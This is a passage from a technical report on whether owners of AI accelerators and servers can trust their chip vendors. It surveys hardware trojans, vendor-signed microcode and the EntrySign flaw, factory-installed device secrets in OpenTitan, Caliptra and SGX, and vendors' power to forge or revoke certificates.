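The consultants also questioned whether Caliptra was the starting point for measuring the chip's firmware. In the version they examined, another part of the chip had to load Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra could not measure that part first. They recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware from flash.

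Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but the programmers switched off some of these protections in hundreds of blocks of code. Kisliakov and colleagues report that they did not have time to check them all. They worked mainly from the public source code and looked at parts of the hardware design. They did not examine a manufactured chip, so a vendor could cite the audit truthfully and still sell a chip with a different ROM.

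NXP's laboratories had also reviewed its ROM, and Oxide still found the update flaw. Publishing the source lets others keep looking for flaws after an audit ends.

### Looking inside the chip

An inspector can check a chip against its design by removing material from it and photographing the circuits with a scanning electron microscope. Most research on this concerns hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits, and assumes that the foundry made them while manufacturing the chip.

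In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed how hard such a change might be to see. Chipmakers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts. By swapping the type of dopant in a few transistors, they could make a logic gate give the same output whatever its input, without altering any wires. They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers. An attacker could reduce the uncertainty in those numbers to any chosen number of bits. At 32 bits, a computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

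Changes to whole cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip, are easier to see. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how reliably inspectors could find such changes in chips from four manufacturing generations. The researchers could not alter finished chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, so one team altered the design files to create ten differences between each chip and its design. The other team had to find the differences by comparing the files with microscope images of the chips.

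| Manufacturing generation | Cells in the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 |

Finding 37 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, but the chips were small. The imaged area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while a large AI accelerator covers several hundred square millimetres and is made with a much finer process.

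Puschner and colleagues hoped that cleaner images and better software would find the three missed changes. In March 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, and their software found every change in the original test. But they also found pairs of cells that do different jobs and look the same from the back of the chip. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. The 28 nm library had five pairs that were indistinguishable by their measure, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, though some of its pairs were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers expect the problem to get worse in chip generations with smaller features.

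To show the consequences, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat all software as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chips. As a defence, they propose designing the chip without the lookalike cells, so that any swap becomes visible. In their 28 nm design, this meant avoiding nine types of cell and increased area, delay and power by less than 0.05% each. Only the chip's designer can do this, so a buyer would have to ask the vendor for it.

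### Inspecting a chip without destroying it

Electron microscopy of this kind destroys the chip. Some X-ray methods do not, but the ones that can show individual transistors need a particle accelerator. Huang's infrared method is much cheaper. Silicon becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths just longer than visible light, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip already on its circuit board.

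The images show large structures such as blocks of memory, but not individual logic gates. Huang's sharpest picture has a resolution of about 1.1 microns per pixel, while a typical gate in a 28 nm chip is 0.8 microns tall. The method works only on packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, and it cannot show a change of dopant.

Huang therefore suggests combining infrared inspection with a self-test that is hard to fake. The test would mix data from the chip's normal operation into its answer, so a trojan would need extra circuits to track that data. With enough data in the test, those circuits would be large enough for the camera to see.

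Later work has made the method more precise without removing this limit. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, reports that infrared images of a 22 nm chip cannot show individual memory cells but can be used to bound how many bits a block of memory holds. Such a bound is useful because a designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory from the software that checks a computer at start-up. *Baochip-1x*, also on bunnie studios, describes a mostly open 22 nm security chip that Huang designed to suit infrared inspection. No maker of AI accelerators appears to have offered buyers anything similar.

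### What a sample can prove

A buyer who uses a destructive method can inspect only some of its chips and has to infer the condition of the rest. If k chips in a delivery of N contain a trojan, the chance that a random sample of n misses all of them is:

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose a data-centre operator buys a thousand network adapters, ten of which somebody has altered, and destroys 20 at random to inspect them. Even if the inspection detects every alteration in those 20, the operator will miss all ten altered adapters 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to destroy about 260. If an attacker has altered a single adapter, meant for one particular server, a sample of 20 will include it only 2% of the time.

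Sampling works far better against a change that affects every chip, because examining one chip is then enough. A backdoor designed by the vendor would normally affect every chip. But Puschner and colleagues, like Dorschel and colleagues, assume that the design files can be trusted and look for differences between the chip and those files. If the vendor put the backdoor in the design, the chip will match the files and this method won't detect it.

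The buyer of a closed commercial chip usually cannot make the comparison, because the vendor keeps the design files. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that without a trusted reference, reading the images is subjective and error-prone. An open design gives the buyer a reference that outsiders can examine for backdoors. The buyer still has no reference for the chip's proprietary parts, such as the memories in an OpenTitan chip.

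## Microcode and other firmware that only the vendor can sign

After selling a chip, the vendor can still change much of the code that runs above the boot ROM, though not the boot ROM itself. Server processors, accelerators and security chips run some firmware that the hardware accepts only with the vendor's signature. A buyer who has installed its own keys wherever the server allows still depends on this firmware, and the vendor can sign a new version at any time. In a server's main processor, the lowest layer of such firmware is microcode, which implements some of the processor's instructions.

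### What microcode does

Server processors from Intel and AMD translate each instruction in a program into simpler internal operations. A fast decoder handles simple instructions such as additions. For instructions too complex for the decoder, the processor runs a short microcode program, which can contain branches and subroutines but appears to other software as a single instruction. Kollenda's talk on AMD's Zen processors, *The Angry Path to Zen*, gives the examples of RDRAND, which returns a random number, and WRMSR, which changes the processor's own settings.

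The factory puts the original microcode in read-only memory inside the processor. AMD's processors have accepted updates to it since at least 2003, so that AMD can correct mistakes without replacing chips. An update reaches the processor as follows:

1. The vendor signs the update with its private key and distributes it to server makers, and often to operating system developers as well.
2. The server's UEFI firmware contains a copy and loads it at every start. The operating system can load a newer copy later, without a restart.
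3. The processor checks the signature. AMD's processors do this much as a boot ROM does, using a hash of AMD's public key that is fixed in the hardware.
4. If the signature is valid, the processor copies the update into a small temporary memory and uses it in place of the original microcode for the affected instructions.

Mainstream processors have no flash memory of their own to store microcode updates, so an update disappears when the power goes off, and the processor next starts with its factory microcode. To change a server's behaviour permanently, the vendor would need the server's firmware or operating system to reload the update at every start.

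### What a signed update could change

Secure boot and attestation rely on the processor to carry out instructions correctly. If a microcode update changed what an instruction does, the owner's firmware could pass every signature check and still behave in a way the owner did not intend.

Researchers at Google made RDRAND return a fixed value, according to the technology site TechSpot. If a server generated its secret keys from that instruction alone, anyone who knew about the change could work them out. Operating systems that mix in other sources of randomness would limit the damage. A malicious update could also, in principle, make WRMSR appear to succeed without applying a setting that protects memory.

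In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues wrote their own microcode for two older AMD designs, K8 and K10. Some of their programs were trojans that a web page could trigger, letting an attacker run code remotely or attack encryption. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) used K8 microcode for protection, including a new mechanism for accepting updates, so a single signed update can change the rules for accepting the next one.

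There appears to be no public evidence that Intel or AMD has issued a harmful update. But the signature check doesn't use any key belonging to the owner, so a buyer has to rely on the vendor not to misuse the signing key and to keep it safe.

### EntrySign, the flaw in AMD's signature check

In September 2024, five researchers at Google told AMD that they could load microcode that AMD had never signed. They announced the flaw, which they named EntrySign, in February 2025 and published the details in March.

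The flaw was in how AMD's processors computed hashes. A secure hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. AMD instead used AES-CMAC, which lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message has not changed. Anyone who has the key can construct a different message that produces the same output. Every processor needs the key to check updates, so extracting it from one processor compromises all the others that use the same key.

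Google researchers, quoted by Solar Designer (2025) on a security mailing list, report that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a US government standard. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers could make new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, so the processor accepted their signatures as AMD's.

AMD first listed the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations as affected and added Zen 5 in April 2025, so the flaw covered EPYC server processors from the 7001 to the 9005 series. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025).

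An attacker needs administrator rights to exploit EntrySign. On an ordinary server, an administrator can already read and change almost everything, so the flaw gives an attacker little extra power. It matters far more for confidential computing, which is meant to protect a cloud customer from the cloud operator's administrators. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator never has. The customer can use attestation to check what the machine was running when it started.

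Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that customers still have to trust AMD's microcode and security firmware. They write that the technology "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". The EntrySign vulnerability undermined that trust by letting an operator's administrator load malicious microcode and then read or alter the customer's data.

AMD's correction gives the processor a new routine that checks updates with a secure hash function. The faulty routine is in the processor's ROM and returns whenever the power is cut, so AMD's secure processor, which starts first, now installs the new routine before the main cores can load any microcode. An operating system update comes too late to do this. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires new firmware from the server maker. AMD released the correction for most of the affected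 EPYC series to server makers in December 2024 and planned to release the correction for the 9005 series in April 2025. A customer can confirm through attestation that a server has the correction.

The correction also made owners more dependent on server makers. According to AMD's bulletin, the operating system can no longer load microcode on some older EPYC processors once they have the new firmware. On the 7003 and 9004 series, it can load later microcode only if the server maker's firmware is recent enough.

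Some owners found the flaw useful. Kollenda and colleagues use unpatched machines to write and test their own microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, which normally only AMD could do. But the flaw gave the same ability to any attacker with administrator rights, and a cloud customer couldn't tell from attestation whose microcode was running. To let owners sign microcode safely, a vendor would have to include the owner's key in the attestation report, so that customers could decide whether to trust that key.

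### How much outsiders can read

Intel encrypts its microcode updates and AMD encrypts those for Zen, so an owner cannot open the file to see what has changed. Researchers have had to extract microcode from the processors.

The fullest public account of Intel's microcode covers Goldmont, a low-power design. Ermolov and colleagues extracted and decoded most of Goldmont's microcode. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) says that, to its authors' knowledge, Goldmont is the only Intel design whose microcode is public. The microcode resembles ordinary software. Each complex instruction has an entry point to a program of small operations, which can branch depending on a condition. The processor sometimes guesses wrongly which way a branch will go, and the paper shows that attackers can exploit these errors, as they can in ordinary programs.

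Goldmont is not a mainstream server design, so owners of Intel servers cannot use this work to read their processors' updates. Owners of AMD servers are only slightly better off. Kollenda's team photographed the ROM of a Zen 1 processor with an electron microscope and worked out how some instructions operate, but Kollenda says the team still doesn't understand a lot.

### Security firmware outside the main cores

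AMD's secure processor also creates the encryption keys for confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. Its firmware, apart from the boot ROM, is stored in the motherboard's flash memory in the same image as the UEFI firmware, and needs AMD's signature.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, known as Milan, have fuses that can hold the hash of a custom public key. If these fuses are not blank, the boot ROM uses their hash instead of the hash of AMD's key. Programming them would transfer the root of trust itself, but AMD had not disclosed the feature and appears to offer buyers no procedure for using it.

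Shen and Qin argue that processors with SEV-SNP should not support custom keys, because cloud customers rely on AMD's signature for protection against the server's owner. An owner who could sign the secure processor's firmware could defeat that protection. The best argument for vendor-only signing is that it lets a customer trust a server without trusting the company that owns it. This argument is much weaker for a company that runs only its own work on its own servers.

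Intel divides these jobs differently. Its management engine, a small computer in the chipset, runs firmware that Intel signs and that server makers normally distribute with their UEFI updates. Owners cannot replace this firmware with their own, but the US National Security Agency obtained a switch that turns much of the engine off. For confidential computing, Intel has Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), in which an Intel-signed program called the TDX module runs on the main cores and separates the customer's virtual machines from the operator's software.

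AI accelerators also run firmware for jobs such as starting the chip and managing its power. Since none of the large AI chip companies has published a way for buyers to install a firmware key, a buyer should assume that only the vendor can sign this code unless a contract provides otherwise.

### Whether a vendor could replace OpenTitan's ROM_EXT

OpenTitan's ROM_EXT enforces the owner's keys but needs only the vendor's signature. If the vendor could replace ROM_EXT without the owner's cooperation, it could also replace the rules that protect the owner.

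The chip's flash memory can hold two copies of ROM_EXT. The ROM first tries the copy with the higher security version, or the one with the higher release number if the security versions are equal. Once a newer signed copy is in flash, the chip will run it at the next start.

The vendor can also limit a signature to particular chips, because OpenTitan lets the signer include all or part of a device's identification number in what it signs. The vendor could therefore sign a ROM_EXT that runs only on one customer's chip, and other customers would have no reason to receive that file.

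Getting the file into the flash is harder. OpenTitan's published documents describe no way for the vendor to send a new ROM_EXT to a chip remotely. The main design has no network connection, so the file would normally have to pass through the owner's firmware. OpenTitan's source file *rom_ext.c* shows that the chip locks its flash according to the owner's settings before that firmware starts. The owner can use these settings to control which areas the firmware may overwrite.

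Rescue mode may be a second route, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether it can reach the areas that hold ROM_EXT. The owner can limit which part of the flash rescue mode overwrites, but if the owner sets no rules, the chip allows every rescue command.

In the published design, the vendor can sign a new ROM_EXT by itself but probably needs the owner's help to install it remotely. Physical access, loose rescue settings or a flaw in the owner's firmware could let the vendor install it without that help. The vendor could also have shipped the chip with a ROM_EXT that ignores the owner's flash settings, which could have the same effect.

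A replacement should at least be visible. The chip includes a measurement of ROM_EXT in its attestation keys, so a new version leads to a new certificate. The small section of ROM_EXT that takes this measurement is meant to be permanent, but the code also allows for chips on which the factory has not switched on the check that keeps the section unchanged. On those chips, a vendor might replace the section too and falsify the measurement. Buyers should ask for chips with the check switched on.

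### Signing an update and delivering it

Vendor-signed firmware is less of a threat if the owner controls every way it can reach the server, because a vendor with a signing key but no access to the server can prepare an update but needs someone else to install it.

In practice, the owner usually installs the updates, to get security fixes. The owner can test an operating system's microcode package before installing it. It has less choice with UEFI updates, because the server maker may combine microcode, security firmware and its own changes in one file, and the owner has to take all of them to get one fix.

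Waiting for the server maker's update also delays fixes. For a 2025 flaw in SEV-SNP, AMD released separate microcode for Milan on July 14 and the full firmware package on September 4, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Server makers then had to build the package into their own updates. An owner who could load the microcode separately could have had the fix at least 52 days earlier than one who waited for the server maker.

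The signature check doesn't depend on who delivers the file. An attacker who takes over the operating system or the management controller can install any version the vendor has signed, including one the owner has rejected, so an owner who wants to control delivery must also guard those routes. Caliptra's dual signing makes this easier because it works whatever route the file takes.

A cautious owner could keep its servers on an isolated network, allow only manual updates, save a copy of every update file and record the version each processor reports. The owner could then detect an unexpected change of version, but couldn't tell from these records what the new code does. The vendor chooses the version number, so two different updates could carry the same one. Comparing a file's hash with the hashes of other customers' copies would be a better way to detect an update aimed at one buyer, though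 AMD makes this harder by distributing some firmware packages under non-disclosure agreements.

Owners who refuse all updates also go without fixes for faults in the processor. On Zen 5 processors, the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED, another instruction that supplies random numbers, could return zero too often while reporting success. The 64-bit form was unaffected. AMD planned a microcode correction and suggested software workarounds until it arrived. An owner who refused the update would have had to make sure that none of its software relied on the faulty forms. Owners who refused the EntrySign correction would have left their processors open to microcode from anyone with administrator rights, which is a much greater danger to most of them than a malicious update from AMD.

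### Minimum versions and the way back

A signature doesn't normally expire, so an old version of the firmware remains valid after the vendor has found a flaw in it. An attacker could reinstall the old version and use the flaw. To prevent this, a device or a remote customer can refuse firmware below a minimum security version, as Caliptra does with the counter in its fuses. This also prevents the owner from returning to a version below that minimum.

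Who sets the minimum varies:

| What the minimum applies to | Who sets it |
| --- | --- |
| SEV-SNP firmware on AMD's secure processor | The server's operator, by committing to a version |
| A server that a confidential-computing customer is willing to use | The customer, often following the vendor's advice |
| The owner's bootloader on an OpenTitan chip | The owner |
| Caliptra's firmware | Whoever can burn the version fuses, using numbers that the vendor assigns |

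OpenTitan gives owners the most freedom over their own code. A command from the owner's firmware can raise the bootloader's minimum firmware version but not lower it. The command can't raise the minimum above the highest version of valid firmware already on the chip, so a malicious command can't leave the chip with nothing to run. The owner can later return to older firmware by resetting the minimum with a new owner block. The owner has no such control over ROM_EXT. When the flash holds valid old and new copies of ROM_EXT, the ROM runs the one to which the vendor gave the higher version number.

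In confidential computing, vendors influence the minimum firmware version even where they don't set it. AMD's security bulletins list the lowest version that contains each fix, and customers can reject servers that report anything lower. *TrustMee* (2026) describes how a customer's software checks an Intel TDX machine using reference data it fetches from Intel. An operator may be free to refuse an update but could lose customers who require it.

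Milan has no mechanism to stop the secure processor from running an older signed bootloader. AMD instead tied the version to the key that signs attestation reports, so that old firmware could run but could not pass itself off as new. The processor starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form:

T(255) = root seed

T(i − 1) = H(T(i))

Firmware with security version v gets a key based on T(v). Hashing T(v) with the function H gives T(v−1), and nobody can feasibly reverse H. Version 24 can therefore hash T(24) four times to get T(20), but version 20 cannot compute T(24). An attacker who installs version 20 and takes control of it can forge reports for version 20 and below, but a customer who requires version 24 will reject those reports.

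The scheme fails if anyone learns the root seed, because they can then compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from Milan processors using software alone, and reported the last part of their attack to AMD in April 2026. With the seed, they could forge reports for any version, including versions AMD had not yet released. A customer using a Milan server can therefore no longer trust the reported version if the operator might be dishonest, however high a minimum version the customer requires.

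## Secrets and certificates created at the factory

Shen and Qin had to attack AMD's processors to get the root seeds. A vendor may have an easier way to get a chip's device secret, because it could have kept a copy when it made the chip. The vendor usually also runs the certificate authority that certifies the chip's identity. Transferring ownership changes whose signature the firmware needs, but the vendor can still use a stored secret or the certificate authority, because neither requires it to sign firmware.

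### How a factory makes a device secret

Richardson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, names three main methods of making a device's identity key after vegetables:

- Avocado: the device generates its own private key and gives the factory only the public key.
- Broccoli: the factory generates the key pair and installs it in the device.
- Carrot: the chip supplier puts a secret seed in the chip and gives a copy to the company that builds the device. The device and the company each run the same calculation on the seed and get the same key pair, so the company can certify the public key without handling the device.

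The taxonomy is a draft from the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force. It isn't a standard, and it doesn't rank the methods.

CHIPS Alliance allows a fourth method for Caliptra chips, in which the chip combines its own random number with a value from the factory. Chipmakers can also use a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny, uncontrollable manufacturing differences.

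| Source of the secret | What the vendor could keep | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip's own random number generator (avocado) | The public key, but not the secret | The chip's random numbers may be poor |
| A machine in the factory (broccoli) | The secret | People or equipment in the factory could copy it |
| A shared seed (carrot) | The seed, from which it can recompute the private key | The seeds have to travel safely between two companies |
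| The chip and the factory together | The factory's contribution | If the chip's contribution is predictable, the vendor can work out the secret |
| Physical variation (PUF) | The secret, if the factory reads it out | The buyer can't tell whether anyone read it out |

On-chip generation is the best of these for a buyer worried about the vendor, provided the chip's random number generator works. Richardson cites a case in which researchers surveyed public keys, found signs of a faulty generator, and recovered private keys.

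The circuit behind a physically unclonable function (PUF) may be impossible to clone, but the number it produces is as easy to copy as any other. According to an earlier revision of the taxonomy, by Richardson (2025), suppliers sometimes base the carrot method's seed on a PUF. The vendor can't know such a seed before the chip exists. But the carrot method requires the supplier to give the seed to another company, so somebody has to read it out of the chip and could keep a copy.

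OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* shows what the vendor's equipment sees when it injects a secret:

1. The chip makes a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the provisioning appliance, a server with a hardware security module. It adds a code that only a real chip should be able to compute.
2. The appliance checks the code, generates the device secrets and encrypts them so that only this chip can read them.
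3. The chip decrypts the secrets and stores them.

The encryption hides the secrets from the companies that manufacture, package and test the chip, which OpenTitan doesn't trust with them, but not from the appliance that generated them. If the chip generates its own secrets instead, the appliance receives only the public key and signs a certificate for it.

A vendor that injects secrets can promise to delete its copies. Richardson points out that if the factory installs each key immediately and never stores it, a thief has very little time to steal it. However, the factory then cannot prepare keys and certificates in advance, which removes much of the convenience of injection. The buyer cannot check the vendor's promise, because the chip behaves the same whether or not the vendor kept a copy of its secret.

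Some device makers buy a secure element, a separate security chip that arrives with a key inside, so that they do not have to generate keys themselves. The supplier of the secure element often runs the certificate authority too. A buyer may therefore depend on a company it has no contract with.

### Which keys OpenTitan's vendor could recompute

A copy of the device secret doesn't necessarily give the vendor every key on the chip, because later keys can depend on other inputs. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the formulas in full, with bars joining the inputs to each key derivation function (KDF):

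CreatorRootKey = KDF(RootKey, HardwareRevisionSecret | RomHash | HealthStateMeasurement | DeviceIdentifier | SoftwareBindingValue)

OwnerIntermediateKey = KDF(CreatorRootKey, CreatorSeed | SoftwareBindingValue)

OwnerKey = KDF(OwnerIntermediateKey, OwnerSeed | SoftwareBindingValue)

The chip uses the formulas to make two sets of keys, one for attestation and one for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only this chip can read it. The sets differ in the SoftwareBindingValue. For attestation, this value is a measurement of the chip's settings or firmware, so a change to either produces a new identity. For sealing, the value can stay the same through approved firmware updates, so the owner can still read the sealed data afterward.

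Suppose a vendor injected the RootKey into an operator's chip and kept a copy. The table shows whether it would have the other inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from | Would the vendor have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HardwareRevisionSecret | The vendor builds it into the circuits | Yes |
| RomHash | The chip computes it from the ROM | Yes |
| HealthStateMeasurement | The chip's life-cycle stage and debug mode | Yes, since it can work out the normal values |
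| DeviceIdentifier | The factory writes it, and software can read it | Yes |
| SoftwareBindingValue in the first two formulas | Factory settings and ROM_EXT | Yes |
| CreatorSeed | The vendor stores it in flash at the factory | Only if it kept a copy of this too |
| OwnerSeed | Provisioned when ownership changes | Not if the chip generates it honestly |
| SoftwareBindingValue in the third formula | The owner's settings and firmware | Only if it can get or guess them |

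With the RootKey, the vendor can compute the CreatorRootKey. If it also kept the CreatorSeed, it can compute the OwnerIntermediateKey. It can't compute the OwnerKey without the OwnerSeed, even if it has a complete copy of the owner's firmware. Data the owner sealed with keys derived from the OwnerKey is therefore safe from the vendor.

The vendor could still impersonate the chip. The chip's factory identity, which the vendor certifies, comes from the CreatorRootKey, and the chip uses it to certify the owner's identity key. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a second input to the factory identity, a random value that the factory stores in flash, so the vendor would need a copy of that too. With both, the vendor could invent an owner identity and sign a certificate for it. Anyone who checked only that the certificates led back to the vendor would accept the invented identity, but an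 owner that had recorded its chip's real identity key would notice the difference.

OpenTitan's documents are ambiguous about who provisions the OwnerSeed. *Identities and Root Keys* says in one place that the Silicon Creator provisions it "at Ownership Transfer time". In the transfer specification, ROM_EXT generates the owner's root secret randomly on the chip, and a comment in the reference code describes a function that replaces it with new entropy. So the vendor's code supplies the value, but the vendor need not learn it. Replacing the value prevents the new owner from deriving the old owner's keys.

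The owner still has to trust ROM_EXT here. On some chips ROM_EXT can read the OwnerSeed, although the owner's software can't, and a malicious version could generate a value the vendor can predict. An owner that wants more protection can add its own secrets after the transfer. In *Device Provisioning*, the owner's server encrypts these secrets for the chip, and the chip stores them in flash pages available to the owner.

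The Earl Grey 1.0.0 version of OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* includes the owner's secret one step earlier, in the formula for the OwnerIntermediateKey. A vendor that kept the RootKey of a chip built this way could compute the CreatorRootKey but none of the keys after it.

### How a Caliptra owner adds a secret

Caliptra also mixes in a secret that is added after the chip leaves the factory, at a time the owner chooses. Each chip has a factory identity, or IDevID, which depends on the device secret and never changes. Its local identity, or LDevID, depends on both the device secret and the later secret, called field entropy, which is random data stored in two 16-byte fuse slots.

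An operator with a new adapter would use the slots as follows:

1. The operator tells the chip to program one or both slots.
2. The chip restarts, derives a new local identity and signs a certificate for it with its factory identity.
3. The operator checks the certificate and records the new public key.
4. From then on, the operator accepts attestation from this adapter only if it leads back to the recorded key.

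A single slot holds 128 bits. Someone who has the device secret but not the slot's contents would have to try up to 2^128 values (about 3.4 × 10^38) to find the new private key, which is more than any computer can try.

The weak point is step 3. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker may already have the device secret, and so can sign with the factory identity. An attacker who can also intercept messages between the adapter and the operator's registration server can generate their own local identity, sign a certificate for it and send it in place of the real one. The certificate would be valid, so the operator would record the attacker's key.

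The operator therefore needs more than the certificate to confirm that it is talking to the real adapter. For example, a technician could connect each new adapter by cable to a registration machine with no other network connection. After registration, the operator should reject any other local identity that the factory identity certifies, unless the adapter repeats the whole process.

Field entropy protects well against a leaked database. If a thief steals the vendor's records a year after the operator registered its adapters, the records won't contain the values the operator's chips wrote into their fuses. Field entropy also protects well against a vendor that kept the secrets but built the chips honestly.

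Programming a slot doesn't protect against dishonest hardware, because the chip itself derives the local identity. Suppose a vendor designed a chip to ignore the contents of the slots and derive the local identity from the device secret and the number of slots in use. The operator would program a slot and see a new public key, as expected, but the vendor could compute the matching private key.

Field entropy can also run out, since the first owner may use both slots. CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect second-hand buyers to have any unused slots. The chip still works, and its local identity still depends on the first owner's entropy. Someone would need both that entropy and the device secret to impersonate the chip, so a vendor would need the first owner's help or a way to read the fuses. If a chip goes back for repair after its owner has programmed the slots, an attacker could read its fuses,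 and CHIPS Alliance says field entropy gives no protection in that case.

OpenTitan's approach suits resale better, because the chip can replace the owner's secret at every transfer. Caliptra's fuses are harder to read or alter than flash, but each slot can be programmed only once.

### What Intel keeps and what it says it deletes

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run part of a program in an enclave, a protected area that the operating system can't read. Each SGX processor has two factory secrets, which Intel treats differently.

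According to *SinClave* (2023), Intel generates the provisioning secret at a special facility and keeps a copy to identify the processor later. The paper describes the seal secret, which protects data that enclaves store, as generated by the processor and unknown to Intel.

Intel's account differs slightly. In a support article last reviewed in July 2024, Intel says it generates the seal keys at random during manufacturing, burns them into fuses and then "removes all traces of the key from its systems". This wording implies that Intel's systems held each key at some point. If so, customers are relying on Intel to have deleted the keys.

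Sources also disagree about how the key that identifies a processor in remote attestation is derived. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the documentation for a product that uses SGX, says it is derived from the provisioning secret, which Intel knows. By that account, Intel could probably recompute the identification key of any SGX processor. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* says the key is derived from both the provisioning secret and the seal secret, in which case Intel would need both to recompute it. The article adds that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the provisioning secret, so outsiders can't easily determine which account is correct.

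SGX also lets the owner set a value called the owner epoch. The Intel paper *Innovative technology for attestation and sealing* (2013) describes it as a persistent value, and says that changing it changes all the keys available to software. Intel intended sellers to change the epoch when they sell the hardware, so that data sealed during their ownership becomes unreadable.

The epoch has 128 bits, the same as one of Caliptra's slots, but changing it doesn't give the processor a new identity, because the processor uses zero in place of the epoch when it derives the keys for Intel's provisioning service. The epoch could still protect sealed data even if Intel had kept a copy of the seal secret, as long as Intel didn't also learn the epoch.

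### Certifying a chip that doesn't exist

A vendor that never kept a single device secret could still deceive someone who relies on attestation. It would take three steps:

1. The vendor generates a key pair on an ordinary computer.
2. Its certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The certificate can carry an invented serial number or that of a real chip.
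3. The computer signs whatever firmware measurements the other party wants to see.

Richardson warns that an attacker who steals a certificate authority's private key can forge identities and impersonate any device. Every signature would be valid, so the other party would believe it was talking to a genuine chip with approved firmware. The vendor already has the key and would not need to steal it. Intel, for example, issues the certificates for all genuine SGX platforms under its own root, according to *Blindfold* (2022). According to Sharemind's documentation, SGX users trust Intel to use its certificate keys only in the documented ways.

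A false certificate is dangerous because it can lead people to trust a fake server. If a data centre sends disk encryption keys to any server that passes attestation, a fake one could collect them. The certificate alone doesn't let the vendor run code on the owner's real chip or decrypt its data.

An outsider may be able to get a false certificate without stealing the certificate authority's key. CHIPS Alliance describes a supply-chain attacker who submits their own public key for certification in place of a chip's. Caliptra 1.0 didn't fully prevent this, and version 2.0 added a check that nobody has altered the chip's certificate request. To guard against the same attack, OpenTitan uses a code that only a real chip should be able to compute.

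Vendors can protect the authority's key by keeping it offline and splitting it among several people so that, for instance, three of five must cooperate to use it. This stops a thief or one dishonest employee from using the key, but the company can still decide to issue a false certificate.

Buyers who commission their own Caliptra chips can certify the chips themselves, as Trippel and colleagues describe, so that the vendor can't certify a fake. The vendor still provisions the device secret, though, and could keep a copy.

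### Nvidia's and AMD's identity chains

Buyers of Nvidia's systems mostly depend on Nvidia's certificate authority. Nvidia does not allow anyone else's certificates for the external roots of trust, but even there an owner could record the chips' public keys and reject any other keys.

The attestation keys in AMD's SEV-SNP change with the firmware's security version. When AMD raises the version, somebody has to certify new keys for processors already in data centres. AMD could keep each processor's root seed and compute the new public keys itself, or it could collect those keys from the processors. If AMD keeps the seeds, it could forge attestation reports from any processor it has sold, so a buyer should ask which method it uses.

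### What revocation can do to an owner

Chip certificates are meant to last as long as the hardware. Caliptra's and OpenTitan's factory certificates both expire on the last day of the year 9999. If a secret leaks, the vendor has to revoke the certificate, which means telling everyone to stop accepting it. The vendor can publish a list of revoked certificates, as Intel (2018) specifies for SGX, or run an online service that reports whether a certificate is still valid, as CHIPS Alliance recommends.

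Revocation is the right response to a stolen root seed like those Shen and Qin extracted, but it also gives the vendor power over chips it has sold. The vendor can revoke an adapter's certificate and cause other people's systems to reject the adapter, though it will still run. For a cloud company whose customers insist on attestation, that could make the hardware useless for much of its business.

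A vendor could cause the same trouble by accident. Revocation lists and online responses expire, and Richardson points out that a vendor that loses its private key can't sign new ones. Systems that require a current list would then reject every chip under that authority, even though the chips are fine. An owner should find out what its systems do when the vendor's list is out of date.

OpenTitan lets a vendor replace the certificate authority with a device registry, a list of the chips that the vendor says are genuine. Each chip signs its own certificate, and the vendor can remove one chip from the list without affecting the others. Buyers have to trust the registry as they would a certificate authority, because whoever controls the registry could add a fake chip.

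A registry also matters for resale. *Device Attestation* notes that if an owner updates ROM_EXT, the factory identity and its certificate may become invalid. Without a registry that successive owners share, the next buyer has to accept whatever certificate the seller provides.

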